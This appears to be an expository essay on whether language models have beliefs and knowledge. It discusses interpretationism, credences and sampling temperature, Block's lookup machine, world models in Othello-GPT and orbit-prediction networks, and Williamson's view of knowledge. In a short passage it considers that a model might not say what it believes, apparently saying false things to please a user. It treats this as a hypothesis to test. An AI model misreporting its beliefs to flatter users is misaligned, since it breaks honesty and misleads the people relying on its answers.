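Dennett grants that the red sequences must have some description purely in terms of how their bits are arranged, but it would be too complicated for anyone to use to make new ones. Some philosophers in the fable say that the boxes only imitate meaning, and that things would be different if the programmers had been hiding inside and working the lights themselves. Dennett disagrees, because the programmers' brains are physical systems too, and how they respond to sentences must have an equally complicated physical description.

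The fable shows that we can know everything about each case and still be unable to answer a general question. A complete record of how a language model produced one answer of "Paris" has the same limit. But the fable is an easier case than a language model. The programmers built B to look up sentences in a store of sentences, so "B believes that whales don't fly" corresponds to something definite inside B. Nobody designed a language model to work that way, and nobody can explain it as the programmers can explain B. The scientists' way of checking also works for language models, because it doesn't depend on the programmers' word. They write new sentences and watch the lights.

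Belief and truth also explain different things in the fable. If both programmers had made the same mistake about whales, the red light would flash for a false sentence. So the lights depend on what B's database contains, while the truth of the sentences explains why two independent databases agree so well.

### Belief as a profile of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks that whether a system has beliefs doesn't depend on deep facts about how its mind or brain is built. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he argues that facts about belief depend on actual and possible behaviour and conscious experience, together with passing mental states that we can understand in those terms. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when she wants one and to say "yes" if asked whether there is any. If she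 learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen, she will conclude that Jennifer is close to some beer. She is also disposed to feel surprise if the fridge turns out to be empty. An octopus or a space alien could have the same belief with entirely different insides.

A language model can have some of these dispositions. It can say "yes" and draw the conclusion about Jennifer, though it can't walk to the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks we might therefore be able to find out whether models have beliefs without examining their architecture.

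A belief about beer shows itself in several ways, so hearing someone say "yes" lets us predict what she will conclude about Jennifer. This makes an explanation in terms of dispositions more informative than one that appeals to opium's dormitive virtue, its power to cause sleep, which shows itself in only one way. Schwitzgebel's account doesn't explain why the dispositions go together, though. Two systems could have the same dispositions for different reasons, and a researcher would have to look beyond the account to find those reasons.

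### From answering questions to having beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) also start from ordinary behaviour. They observe that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. They then add principles that connect one mental state to another. Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering a question is also an action, actions involve intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

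Cappelen and Dever say that behaviour of this kind is strong evidence of a mind. Their view resembles interpretationism, but they don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving this way, and they remain neutral about what beliefs are. Similarly, if we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent.

Their main argument for inferring knowledge from answers concerns someone called Adam, who agrees that the assistant Claude told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They object that we find out what other people know the same way, for example by setting exams. They add that if Claude doesn't know, its correct answers look like an unexplained fluke, whereas if it does, we can expect it to answer other questions about geography.

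But Adam needn't think that the answers are a fluke. A library catalogue reliably gives correct answers without knowing anything, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether a model's use of newly invented names fits the comparison with a library. Adam could also predict future correct answers from Claude's record. "Claude knows" explains more than the record does only if it implies something that the record doesn't, and it's hard to say what that would be while staying neutral about what knowledge is. Attributing intentions and goals to Claude as well as beliefs may help. If it has all three, we should be able to predict what it will do when it meets an obstacle, not only what it will say about Spain.

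Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are excellent at detecting minds. We don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers or our neighbours for machines, and they would put our accuracy at well over 99%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some people, but not for long. A company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its replies. They add that we have talked to language models far more than anyone ever talked to ELIZA.

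This record gives less support than it seems to. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was a person. Someone who followed the rule "If it converses well, it has a mind" would have been right almost every time, but would also attribute a mind to any sufficiently fluent program, whether or not it had one. We can't tell from our successes with people and refrigerators whether we detect minds or only their usual outward signs. Cappelen and Dever recognise this worry, but reply that we don't seem to rely on those signs, because we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us.

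### Degrees of belief as a hypothesis

Researchers often say that a model is, for instance, 95% confident in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that these researchers usually mean this literally. The claim is then that the model has credences, or degrees of belief, of the same kind as people have, and that these help to cause what it does. Treating credences as numbers that summarise a consistent pattern of choices, as many economists do, would give no insight into how the model works, which is what the researchers want.

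The case for attributing credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can find their way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. One explanation is that they have credences about where things are. Keeling and Street think this explanation is possible but not yet the best, because the models might instead be picking up statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. They mention that researchers can train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones better than chance by reading a model's internal activations. This suggests that the model has information about truth, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs. A probe could do just as well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. Even if the model has a belief-like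 state, that state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

A separate problem is how to measure credences. Researchers may ask a model how confident it is, count how often it gives the same answer, or read the probability it assigns to "Yes". All three depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature, T, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The network gives each token k a score x_k, and software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

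p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ_i e^(x_i/T).

Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 75% and 25%, a ratio of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, so "Yes" rises to 90%. Doubling it takes the square root of the ratio, so "Yes" falls to about 63%. The weights stay the same, so if the model's credence is in its weights, these numbers can't all be the credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. This removes the distortion, but they think we would still need a reason to believe that the resulting frequencies reflect credences.

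It is also unclear how to derive a model's credence in a proposition from the probabilities it gives to words. Suppose a model that is asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, other words for yes 15%, words for no 5%, "Probably" 15%, and irrelevant words the remaining 5%. Its credence might be 60%, 75% if we add the synonyms, or about 94% (75/80) if we count only words for yes and no. None of these figures accounts for "Probably", which itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine that degree of confidence with the word's probability. Rewording the question as "Is it true that the tower is in Paris?" may change all the figures.

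These difficulties affect whether the attribution explains anything. If we say that a model answered "Paris" 95 times out of 100 because it is 95% confident, and our only measure of its confidence is that same count, we have explained nothing. The confidence would have to show up in other behaviour, such as how much the model would bet on its answer or how readily it gives way when a user disagrees.

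### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known argument against judging minds by behaviour alone. Block imagines a typed conversation of limited length. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit within the limit and store them in a machine. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as well as a person, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what kind of process produces it.

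No one could build this machine. If a conversation runs to 1,000 words and there are only two sensible choices for each word, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has only billions of weights, so it can't be a table of this kind, though it may have memorised many sentences. Block knew how large his table would be, and replied to this objection that if intelligence consists in a capacity for certain behaviour, then even an impossible machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent.

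Cappelen and Dever think Block's machine counts against theories of what a mind is but not against their own argument, because evidence can be good without being infallible. To challenge their argument, a critic would have to say what the machine lacks, show that nothing can have a mind without it, and show that language models lack it too. An interpretationist needs a further reply, and one option is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system can have a mind if its inputs and outputs are organised like those of a human brain, whatever its internal structure. Someone who agrees with him might also accept that Block's machine has a mind, if its inputs and outputs were rich enough.

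Block's argument is more convincing as an argument about explanation than as an account of intelligence, where it rests on an intuition about a machine that nobody could build. We could predict the machine's replies by saying that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but this wouldn't explain what connects them. Nothing in the machine connects them. They fit together because the programmers knew where the tower was when they wrote the entries. We could show this by changing one entry to "Berlin", which would alter only one conversation. By contrast, editing what a language model stored about the tower also changed the walking directions it gave.

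### Knowers with different insides

Block's machine is an extreme case of a more common situation, in which systems give the same answers but work differently inside. The philosopher L.A. Paul objects that interpretationism is too coarse to distinguish such knowers. Suppose one program adds numbers by carrying digits and another has memorised every sum of two-digit numbers. Both answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34. On questions of this kind, "It knows how to add" works equally well for both, even though they arrive at their answers in very different ways.

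An interpretationist can reply that we should look at more behaviour. Testing three-digit numbers, for example, would expose the program that had memorised its answers. This is often a good reply, but two programs might give the same answer to every sum even though one works in decimal and the other in binary. An interpretationist would then say that both know how to add and only the method differs, which seems right. The method doesn't matter for explaining why both programs output 57. But however many more sums we test, "It knows how to add" is the wrong kind of answer to why one program is slower or breaks down in a particular way.

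Everybody has difficulty deciding how finely to distinguish mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that people typically feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. If the definition of belief included this discomfort, a system that represents the world but never feels uncomfortable might have no beliefs. But a coarse account such as Dennett's might attribute beliefs to chess computers and simple chatbots. The paper suggests that there may be leaner kinds of belief, which a model could have without everything that goes with belief in a person. One of these is having an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the usual causal role of a belief. This would partly answer Paul's objection, but only by using facts about the model's internals.

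### When answers change with the wording

Even someone who cares only about behaviour needs that behaviour to be coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. To attribute beliefs to a system, we therefore have to find goals as well as correct answers.

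Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, provide some of the best evidence that language models have goals. They break a task into steps, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, so it seems natural to say that such an agent believes there is an error in a certain file and wants to fix it. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the goals come from the user's instructions, and that these agents start each session without memory of the last. An agent's tendencies also have several sources, including its training and instructions from the developer and user, which may not form one coherent set of desires.

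They think the most serious threat is instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. If the model says the tower is in Paris when we ask one way and in Lyon when we ask another, neither belief explains both answers. They offer two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

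If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, beliefs can still explain the answers, but "ChatGPT knows where the tower is" would become a claim about one conversation. We would then need another explanation of why millions of these short-lived agents agree about the tower. The idea that the model hides its beliefs needs a test, because any answer fits some combination of belief and motive. For instance, if the model says "Lyon" only to please a user who seems to think the tower is there, it should say "Paris" to users who give no hint of what they think.

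Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a more general argument against attributions, based on failures of this kind. They compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor concludes that he probably memorised her questions. Likewise, if a model fails at tasks that an ability would let it do, that ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

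They accept the form of the argument but warn that a failure may have some other cause. Models have miscounted the *r*s in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. Other failures resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon due to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the mother was the one who died in the riddle. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

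These excuses are good only if we can check them. If the chunks cause the mistake with "strawberry", a model should do better when the user puts a space between the letters. A model should also give fewer automatic answers to a surgeon riddle with unfamiliar characters and setting than to one that closely resembles the original. If a defender explains away each failure without a check of this kind, no evidence can count against the attribution, and it then explains as little as saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to.

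Looking inside a model may not settle the question quickly. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for people who think that beliefs are internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that current methods of matching internal states to beliefs or desires are too fragile to settle it by themselves.

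### Does "it only predicts the next word" make beliefs unnecessary?

A critic may say that we don't need beliefs to explain what a model does, because we already know that it multiplies matrices and predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if accepting the critic's explanation means rejecting the one that mentions beliefs, and the critic's explanation is the better of the two.

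Explaining behaviour by beliefs often doesn't compete with explaining it by internal mechanisms. We can explain why someone opened the fridge by what happened in her neurons or by her belief that there was beer in it, and most people accept both. A critic who treats language models differently has to say why. Predicting text needn't rule out reasoning either, since completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task. But some explanations do compete. If a model says that it feels joy, the many descriptions of joy in its training text plausibly explain why it says so, and this competes with the explanation that it actually feels joy.

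Where the explanations do compete, the critic's is simpler because it doesn't mention beliefs. But simplicity decides between them only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they are not. "It predicts the next token" fits whatever a model says, so it doesn't lead us to expect one answer over another. Their example is a task in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that people can have false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. If a model gives the same answer and we attribute the same understanding to it, we can predict that it will succeed at other tasks about what people think, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that it predicts the next token.

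This is a good reply to critics who mention only the training objective or the arithmetic. It also weakens a reason that two of its authors, Keeling and Street, had given for doubting that models have credences, namely that models might be picking up on statistical patterns in language. Unless someone specifies the patterns, that hypothesis predicts no more than "it predicts the next token" does.

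A critic who proposes a specific shortcut is harder to answer. Suppose the critic says that the model names the place where the story first puts the marble. This predicts that the model will still answer "basket" if Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble to the box, whereas a model that understood what Sally believes would answer "box". Grzankowski and colleagues accept that superficial pattern matching of this kind makes predictions of its own. An attribution of belief has to predict better than the particular shortcuts that could have produced the same answers, and we can often test this by changing the story, without looking inside the model.

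## Knowledge defined as reliable success, and what world models would add

People who disagree about whether language models have beliefs mostly agree that the models get many answers right. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) start from this agreement. They grant that a language model has "instrumental knowledge" if it gives suitable answers to a wide enough range of prompts. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which a person has when she uses an internal model of how things behave to understand what a sentence says about them. For example, if she has worldly knowledge that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, she can work out in her head what would happen if she tried.

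### A remote control and a garden

Instrumental knowledge consists in using an instrument reliably and successfully. Paul, the philosopher who objects that interpretationism can't distinguish knowers with different internal workings, developed the idea in "Instrumental knowledge in animals and machines" (*The Journal of Neuroscience*, January 2026). In one of her examples, a viewer who presses the buttons on a television remote and reliably gets the channel she wants knows how to use the remote, even if she has no idea how it sends a signal to the television. For a language model, the instrument is next-token prediction.

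Paul gives three necessary conditions for knowing something instrumentally. It must be true, the system must have an instrumental belief in it, and that belief must be justified, which requires the system to have produced it reliably. Traditional accounts of knowledge also require truth, belief and justification.

Her example is Koraku-en, a landscape garden in Okayama, Japan. Suppose a model answers that Koraku-en is in Okayama. The answer is true, so if the model also has the corresponding instrumental belief and produces such answers in a way that usually leads to the truth, it meets all three conditions.

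Each condition can fail separately. A model that puts Koraku-en in Kyoto gives a false answer. A model that prints "Okayama" only because the user told it to gives a true answer, but presumably not because it believes the answer. A model that says "Okayama" when asked about any famous Japanese garden is right about Koraku-en but would be wrong about Kenroku-en, which is in Kanazawa, so its way of producing answers isn't reliable.

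### What reliable success can explain

Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions about Japanese gardens correctly. If "it knows about Japanese gardens" means only that it reliably answers such questions correctly, then its knowledge can't explain why it is reliable, just as a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, can't explain why opium makes people sleep. Similarly, we can say that the viewer got the right channel because she knows which button to press on her remote, but pressing it works because of circuits she knows nothing about.

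Instrumental knowledge can still help explain a single answer. If the model had picked at random from the capitals of Japan's 47 prefectures, it would have had a 2% chance of saying "Okayama", compared with about 95% if it has a stable disposition to get such questions right.

The three conditions also help describe what went wrong when an answer is false. If the model says that Koraku-en is in Tokyo, it may have used the same method that gave it the right answers about other gardens. The answer is then one of the five in 100 that the method gets wrong, and the model lacks knowledge because its belief is false. But the conditions don't explain why the method failed on this question. For that we need another fact, such as that Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, which the model may have confused with Koraku-en in Okayama.

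Reliability also depends on which questions we count. Koraku-en is both a famous garden and a sight in Okayama. The model might be right 95% of the time about famous gardens and 60% of the time about sights in Okayama, and Paul's conditions don't settle which figure determines whether it knows where Koraku-en is. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too. If we knew which process inside the model had produced the answer, we could ask how often that process gets things right.

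Yildirim and Paul illustrate the problem with a small test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it said eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. Both questions are about the same physical fact, so GPT-4's measured reliability depends on which wordings we count. It was perfectly reliable on the first wording, but across both, at most 12 of its 20 answers were right, which is little better than chance.

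They suggest that GPT-4 may have treated its task as comparing how plausible two phrases are, based on how often such phrases occur together in text. This would work well for common phrases and badly for rare ones. Unlike the statement that GPT-4 knows the answer, this explanation describes a procedure without mentioning success, and we can use it to predict where the errors should be. Ten answers to each wording are too few to confirm it, though, and we can't draw conclusions from them about the models of 2026.

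The suggestion is part of a more general hypothesis that Yildirim and Paul take from researchers at OpenAI. To predict text well, a model may have to work out what task the text involves. After a long passage, "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) probably introduces a summary, and a sentence in English next to one in French may be a translation. The model would then use the task to predict the next word. It might translate well with very little knowledge of the physical world, by learning how words and phrases in one language correspond to those in another. This hypothesis is about what happens inside the model, so it could explain why the model succeeds. It is not part of what "reliable success" means, because a model could succeed reliably without working this way.

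### Does the map know the way home?

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 letter replying to Yildirim and Paul, deny that language models have knowledge of any kind. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People use these tools to navigate and calculate, and the knowledge belongs to those who make and use them. The tools have no purposes of their own, such as reaching a destination or paying a debt. Similarly, they think a language model performs our tasks and none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

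But even if a map knows nothing, it can help explain why a traveller got home. Its lines correspond to the roads, and a map of another town would have got her lost. In the same way, something inside a language model might explain its correct answers even if we refuse to call it knowledge. A model's success also depends less on its user than an abacus's does. An abacus gives the right sum only if someone moves the beads according to the rules of arithmetic, so much of the explanation lies in what the user knows. Someone who asks a model where Koraku-en is doesn't carry out any of the steps that lead to "Okayama", and nobody can say in full what those steps are.

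Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". Psychologists use it for what people and other animals learn about the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. The viewer with the remote has instrumental knowledge in this sense, because she has learned that pressing a button changes the channel. A model in pretraining has nothing like a button to press, since it only predicts text that people wrote. Posttraining is a closer match, because the model produces answers and the training procedure adjusts its weights according to how well those answers score. But the model may improve without understanding that its answers had any effect.

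Their deeper objection is that you can predict something without understanding its causes. If you see coloured lights on a wall repeating in the order green, yellow, red, you can predict that green will follow red without knowing that the colours come from a traffic light outside, or that they would disappear without it. They claim that no amount of prediction can give a grasp of what it is to make something happen. In their view, people acquire this grasp by acting and by watching others act.

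This argument is stronger for the lights than for text. The lights show only what follows what, but text also includes people's reports of what they did and what happened as a result, such as cutting the power and seeing the lights go out. A model might learn about causes from these reports without acting itself. Whether any model has done so is an empirical question.

Yildirim and Paul's 2024 response in the same journal is subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". They had already offered an answer to the complaint about terminology in their original article, where they suggest that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge, different from the ordinary human kind. They also admit there that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world. Goddu and colleagues count three leaps: treating a model of something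 as if it could become that thing, treating statistical pattern detection as a way to acquire causal knowledge, and treating language models as agents. To explain a model's correct answers by its internal structure, we need only suppose that learning to predict can produce the right structure, which experimenters can test.

### What a world model would add

A world model, in the sense Yildirim and Paul borrow from cognitive science, is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and captures, in simplified form, how it works. Suppose a traveller traces her metro journey on a map with her finger. If the train goes two stops north and she moves her finger two stops up, it should end on the dot for the station where she now is.

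We can write this condition as

h(T(s, a)) = U(h(s), a).

Here s is a state of the world, a is an event, and T(s, a) is the state that results from the event. The function h maps a state of the world to the internal state that represents it, and U updates the internal state. We should get the same internal state if we represent the world after the event as if we represent the world before the event and then update that representation.

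A world model could explain reliable success without circularity because we can describe the model without mentioning the success. The dots on the traveller's map are in a certain order whether or not anybody gets home with it. By comparing that order with the order of the stations, we can work out that someone who follows the map will arrive, or where she will go wrong if two dots are in the wrong order.

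Researchers first have to find such a representation in a language model and then show that the model uses it. They often look for it by training a probe on the model's activations. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it. Testing for reliance requires an intervention. In one study Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased from a model's activations the information about whether a noun is singular or plural. The model became worse at choosing the right verb form, so it must have been using that information.

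Yildirim and Paul think a network trained to predict words may build a model of the world because it has to compress its training text, which is too large to store in its weights. For example, there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, counting 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately. A system without room for a table that large could use the rule for carrying digits instead. Similarly, a few facts about how objects move may account for a vast number of sentences about things falling and rolling. But they stress that there are many ways to compress the same data, and a patchwork of approximate rules may also be short enough.

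They also expect a world model to be only as detailed as the training task requires, because detailed models take more computation to run. A person needs only a rough idea of the slope to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but much more detail to predict its exact path. Likewise, people planning a route through a maze can ignore walls that are nowhere near the route. If language models make the same trade-off, they should do well on common questions that need only a rough model and worse on questions that need a detailed one. This would explain an uneven record better than saying that a language model does or doesn't know physics.

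### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in 2022, on a small network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of her own. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of the squares played. They did not show it the board or tell it the rules. It learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

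It could not have done this by memorising games, because random games almost never repeat after the first few moves. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on games that did begin with that move was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. Similar probes trained on a network with random weights misclassified about a quarter of them.

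Finally, in 1,000 test cases, the researchers changed the activations so that the network would represent one square differently, for instance as holding a white disc instead of a black one. They then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

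These results support an explanation that reliable success alone can't provide. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves because it keeps track of the board, and when researchers change its record of the board, its predictions change to match. Yildirim and Paul conclude that the leap from next-word prediction to world models is realistic. The results also count against what Goddu and colleagues' objection says about the limits of prediction, since this network learned only to predict and ended up representing the board that generated its data. Goddu and colleagues could still reply that the researchers, not the network, intervened, and that the network has no idea what making a move would be.

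In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When discs are labelled this way, linear probes, which are simpler than the probes used in earlier work, can recover the board.

A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network computes the board and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, instead of one general algorithm. One such rule might apply only when someone has just played in a certain corner and the two squares next to it are occupied. Together, the rules give the right board nearly all the time, so saying that the network keeps track of the board still explains why its predictions are legal. Saying that it has worked out the rules of Othello would be misleading, because we would then expect it to treat a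 position in one corner exactly as it treats the same position in another.

Yildirim and Paul also question how far the result extends to ordinary language models. Othello is a tiny world, and Othello-GPT was trained on an enormous number of games. Each square has its own token, whereas sentences are rarely divided into the basic parts of the situation they describe. A world model learned from text might also require a lot of computation.

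The evidence from natural language that they reviewed in 2023 was much weaker. Abdou and colleagues tested whether colours that people find similar also have similar representations in language models. The correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Patel and Pavlick showed models a few examples of colour names from one part of the spectrum, such as reds, and the models then named other colours better than chance. Colour should be an easy case, since three numbers can describe a colour and people often write about colours. Both experiments used older models, and newer ones may match human judgements better.

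### Predicting orbits without the law of force

In 1609 Johannes Kepler announced that planets move in ellipses, and with his laws an astronomer could predict where a planet would be. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that attracts any two bodies to each other:

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also covers comets, tides and falling apples, so someone who knows it can answer many questions that someone who knows only the shape of an orbit can't.

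Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this contrast in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, on examples of the force acting on a planet, and asked it to predict the force in other cases. A network that already represented masses and distances, and used them as Newton's law does, should have learned this task easily, but this one did badly. The formula they found to best fit its predictions looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

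In Paul's terms, the network seems to know instrumentally where a planet will be next. But we can't explain this by saying it has learned Newton's law, though we might easily have thought so from its predictions alone.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by training them further on new tasks about the board. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This fits Yildirim and Paul's idea of a trade-off, since a network that only has to predict the next move can often ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves are legal.

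A network that fails such a test might still represent forces in some form that a short period of further training doesn't bring out, just as a person who knows a law of physics may fail to apply it to an unfamiliar problem. The failure shows that the network didn't readily use Newton's law for a new purpose, but someone would have to look inside the network to show that nothing there corresponds to the law.

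In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues followed up this result by changing how such networks learn. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

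A little arithmetic suggests why the limit made such a difference. If x_t is a planet's position at time t, and a_t is its acceleration (the force on it divided by its mass), then over a short time step Δt

x_{t+1} ≈ 2x_t − x_{t−1} + a_t(Δt)².

The first two terms give where the planet would be if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The network needs the acceleration to correct for the star's pull. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can instead work out the ellipse and extend it.

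Both kinds of network can predict a planet's next position reliably, so both may have the same instrumental knowledge of where it will be. But we would explain their success differently and expect them to fail differently. If a second star passed by and pulled the planet off course, a network that extends ellipses could not account for the new pull, while one that works with forces would at least represent the quantity that needs to change.

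## What knowledge explains that true belief does not

Suppose a language model says that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama, which is true. We could say that the model tends to give this answer, that it truly believes the garden is there, or that it knows this. Many philosophers think belief is enough to explain what someone does, because people act on their beliefs whether or not these amount to knowledge. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven will hurry to catch it, even if it really leaves at midnight. If these philosophers are right, saying that the model knows where the garden is gives it credit for being right but explains no more than saying it has a true belief.

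Timothy Williamson is the best-known opponent of this view. In *A State of Mind*, the first chapter of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, and that believing truly isn't. Someone believes truly that it is raining if they believe it and it is raining. Williamson thinks this combination is no more a single mental state than believing that it is raining at a time when Rome is burning. If knowing is a single mental state, it may explain things that a belief plus a fact about the weather can't.

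### The burglar and the diamond

A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he risks discovery by staying so long. Logins's *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* quotes in full a passage in which Williamson suggests that the burglar did this because he knew, when he went in, that there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief about this would be a worse explanation. Perhaps his only reason for the belief was that someone had told him, falsely, that the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would then have looked under the bed, found nothing and probably gone home.

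Let A be that the burglar ransacks the house all night, K that he knew about the diamond when he went in, and T that he believed truly that it was there but didn't know. Williamson's claim is then

P(A | K) > P(A | T).

He doesn't claim that knowledge always explains more than belief. In his examples, evidence can turn up along the way and change the person's mind. In another example, a man is about to knock on your door and you are tempted not to answer. If he knows you are in, your silence probably won't change his mind, and he will take offence. If he truly believes it without knowing it, he is more likely to conclude that you are out.

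### Challenging a model's correct answers

We can test a language model in a similar way by disputing its correct answers. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has correctly answered 200 questions, and we have some way of telling that it knew 100 of the answers and reached the other 100 by false rules that happened to give the right result. After each answer the user writes "I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. The model stands by 90 of the answers it knew and 60 of the others, so

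P(keeps the answer | K) = 0.9 and P(keeps the answer | T) = 0.6.

If we know only that an answer was correct, the probability that the model will keep it is 75% (150/200). If we also learn that the model knew the answer, this rises to 90%. The difference grows if the user keeps objecting. If a second challenge has the same effect as the first, the model will keep 81% of the answers it knew after both challenges (0.9²), but only 36% of the other correct answers (0.6²).

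Inferring knowledge from persistence is harder. After one challenge, the model knew 90 of the 150 surviving answers, so the probability that it knew a surviving answer has risen only from 50% to 60%. After two challenges, the probability is 81/(81 + 36), or about 69%.

We have to sort the answers into knowledge and mere true belief before challenging them. If we counted an answer as knowledge because the model kept it when challenged, P(keeps the answer | K) would be 1 by definition, and knowledge would not explain why the model kept the answer. We could instead sort the answers by how the model answers related questions, such as where other famous Japanese gardens are.

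### Would a sturdy belief explain as much?

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, accept that knowledge may sometimes predict behaviour better than true belief does, but deny that we need it. They argue that if the man at the door gets no answer and doesn't reconsider his reasons, the silence should discourage him equally whether he knows you are in or merely believes it. Knowledge makes a difference only if he thinks about how he came to believe you are in, because he may then find a mistake that he wouldn't find if he knew. They see no way to tell whether this difference is large enough without assuming implausibly precise probabilities.

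They then suggest that a true belief that will survive scrutiny would explain just as well why he takes offence. The same goes for Williamson's example of a celebrity who kills the witnesses who know she committed a murder. A witness is dangerous to her because his story will hold up in court. He might know that she did it, or just believe it persistently enough to convince a jury.

Logins replies that "will survive scrutiny" is ambiguous. It may mean the belief is stubborn, but people who know things often aren't stubborn about them. Or it may mean the belief is secure because of how it is connected to the truth, and then it sounds like knowledge under another name. Williamson expects this to happen with any substitute for knowledge. If the substitute differs from knowledge, we should be able to change the story so that the difference affects what the person does. He admits that this isn't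 a proof, since there are infinitely many possible substitutes.

When testing a model, it is easy to mistake stubbornness for knowledge. A stubborn model would keep its correct answers when a user objected, but it would also keep its wrong ones, even if the user gave good evidence against them. An experimenter therefore has to challenge both correct and wrong answers, sometimes with good reasons and sometimes without.

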